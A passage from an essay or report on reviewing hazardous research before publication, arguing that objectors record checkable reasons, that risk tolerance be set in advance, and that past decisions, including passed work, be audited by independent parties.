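Asking objectors to write down their reasons deals with that problem better. A reviewer who wants to cut a passage would name it and say, for each criterion, what makes it hazardous. A colleague can check a claim like "This isn't available elsewhere" in an afternoon. An objection that no one can check, such as "I'm not comfortable with this", shouldn't be enough to remove a table.

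Recording each judge's reasons would also help show why the most cautious judgement so often prevails. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* describes a review in which three people rated the strength of published studies, first separately and then together. Their separate ratings agreed very little, but after discussion their joint rating matched the harshest of the three in 21 of 27 cases. The paper's interpretation is that discussion brings real flaws to light. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the strictest reviewer had just worn the others down.

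Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers state what could be harmed and how, and that panel members share their own views in full before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the others. A longer form won't achieve this by itself. The students in their study rated each project before and after answering the government's questions, and on average their ratings didn't change.

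Reasons help least when people agree about the facts but differ over how much risk to accept, so an organisation has to settle how much it will accept in advance. Evans and colleagues borrow from US free speech law the idea that more intrusive restrictions need stronger justification. For an evaluation, a three-month delay in disclosure might need only a plausible concern, while permanently withholding part of the method would have to prevent a serious harm, remove no more than necessary, and be the mildest measure that would work.

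### Checking decisions afterwards

Auditing past decisions can improve later ones, though it can't undo a paper's publication. Rappert lists the lack of information about review outcomes as one reason reviewers flag so little. Some of their predictions are easy to check. If a reviewer wrote that an answer key would stay out of reach of public AI models for two years, somebody can try the questions on a public model every six months. Over a few dozen decisions, these checks would show which reviewers tend to overestimate how long secrets last, but not whether anyone would have misused the material.

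The audit has to include work that reviewers passed, because the cases they object to are too few to learn much from. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014.

It also matters who does the checking. Evans and colleagues want the people who judge research to be independent of those with a stake in the answer, and they cite NIH's power over the NSABB as an arrangement to avoid. An AI company that hires and pays its own auditor has the same problem, though a weak audit would still be better than the usual practice of never checking afterwards. Even in a simple audit six months after the botulinum paper, the auditor would have had to ask whether anyone outside the team had tried the existing antitoxins.
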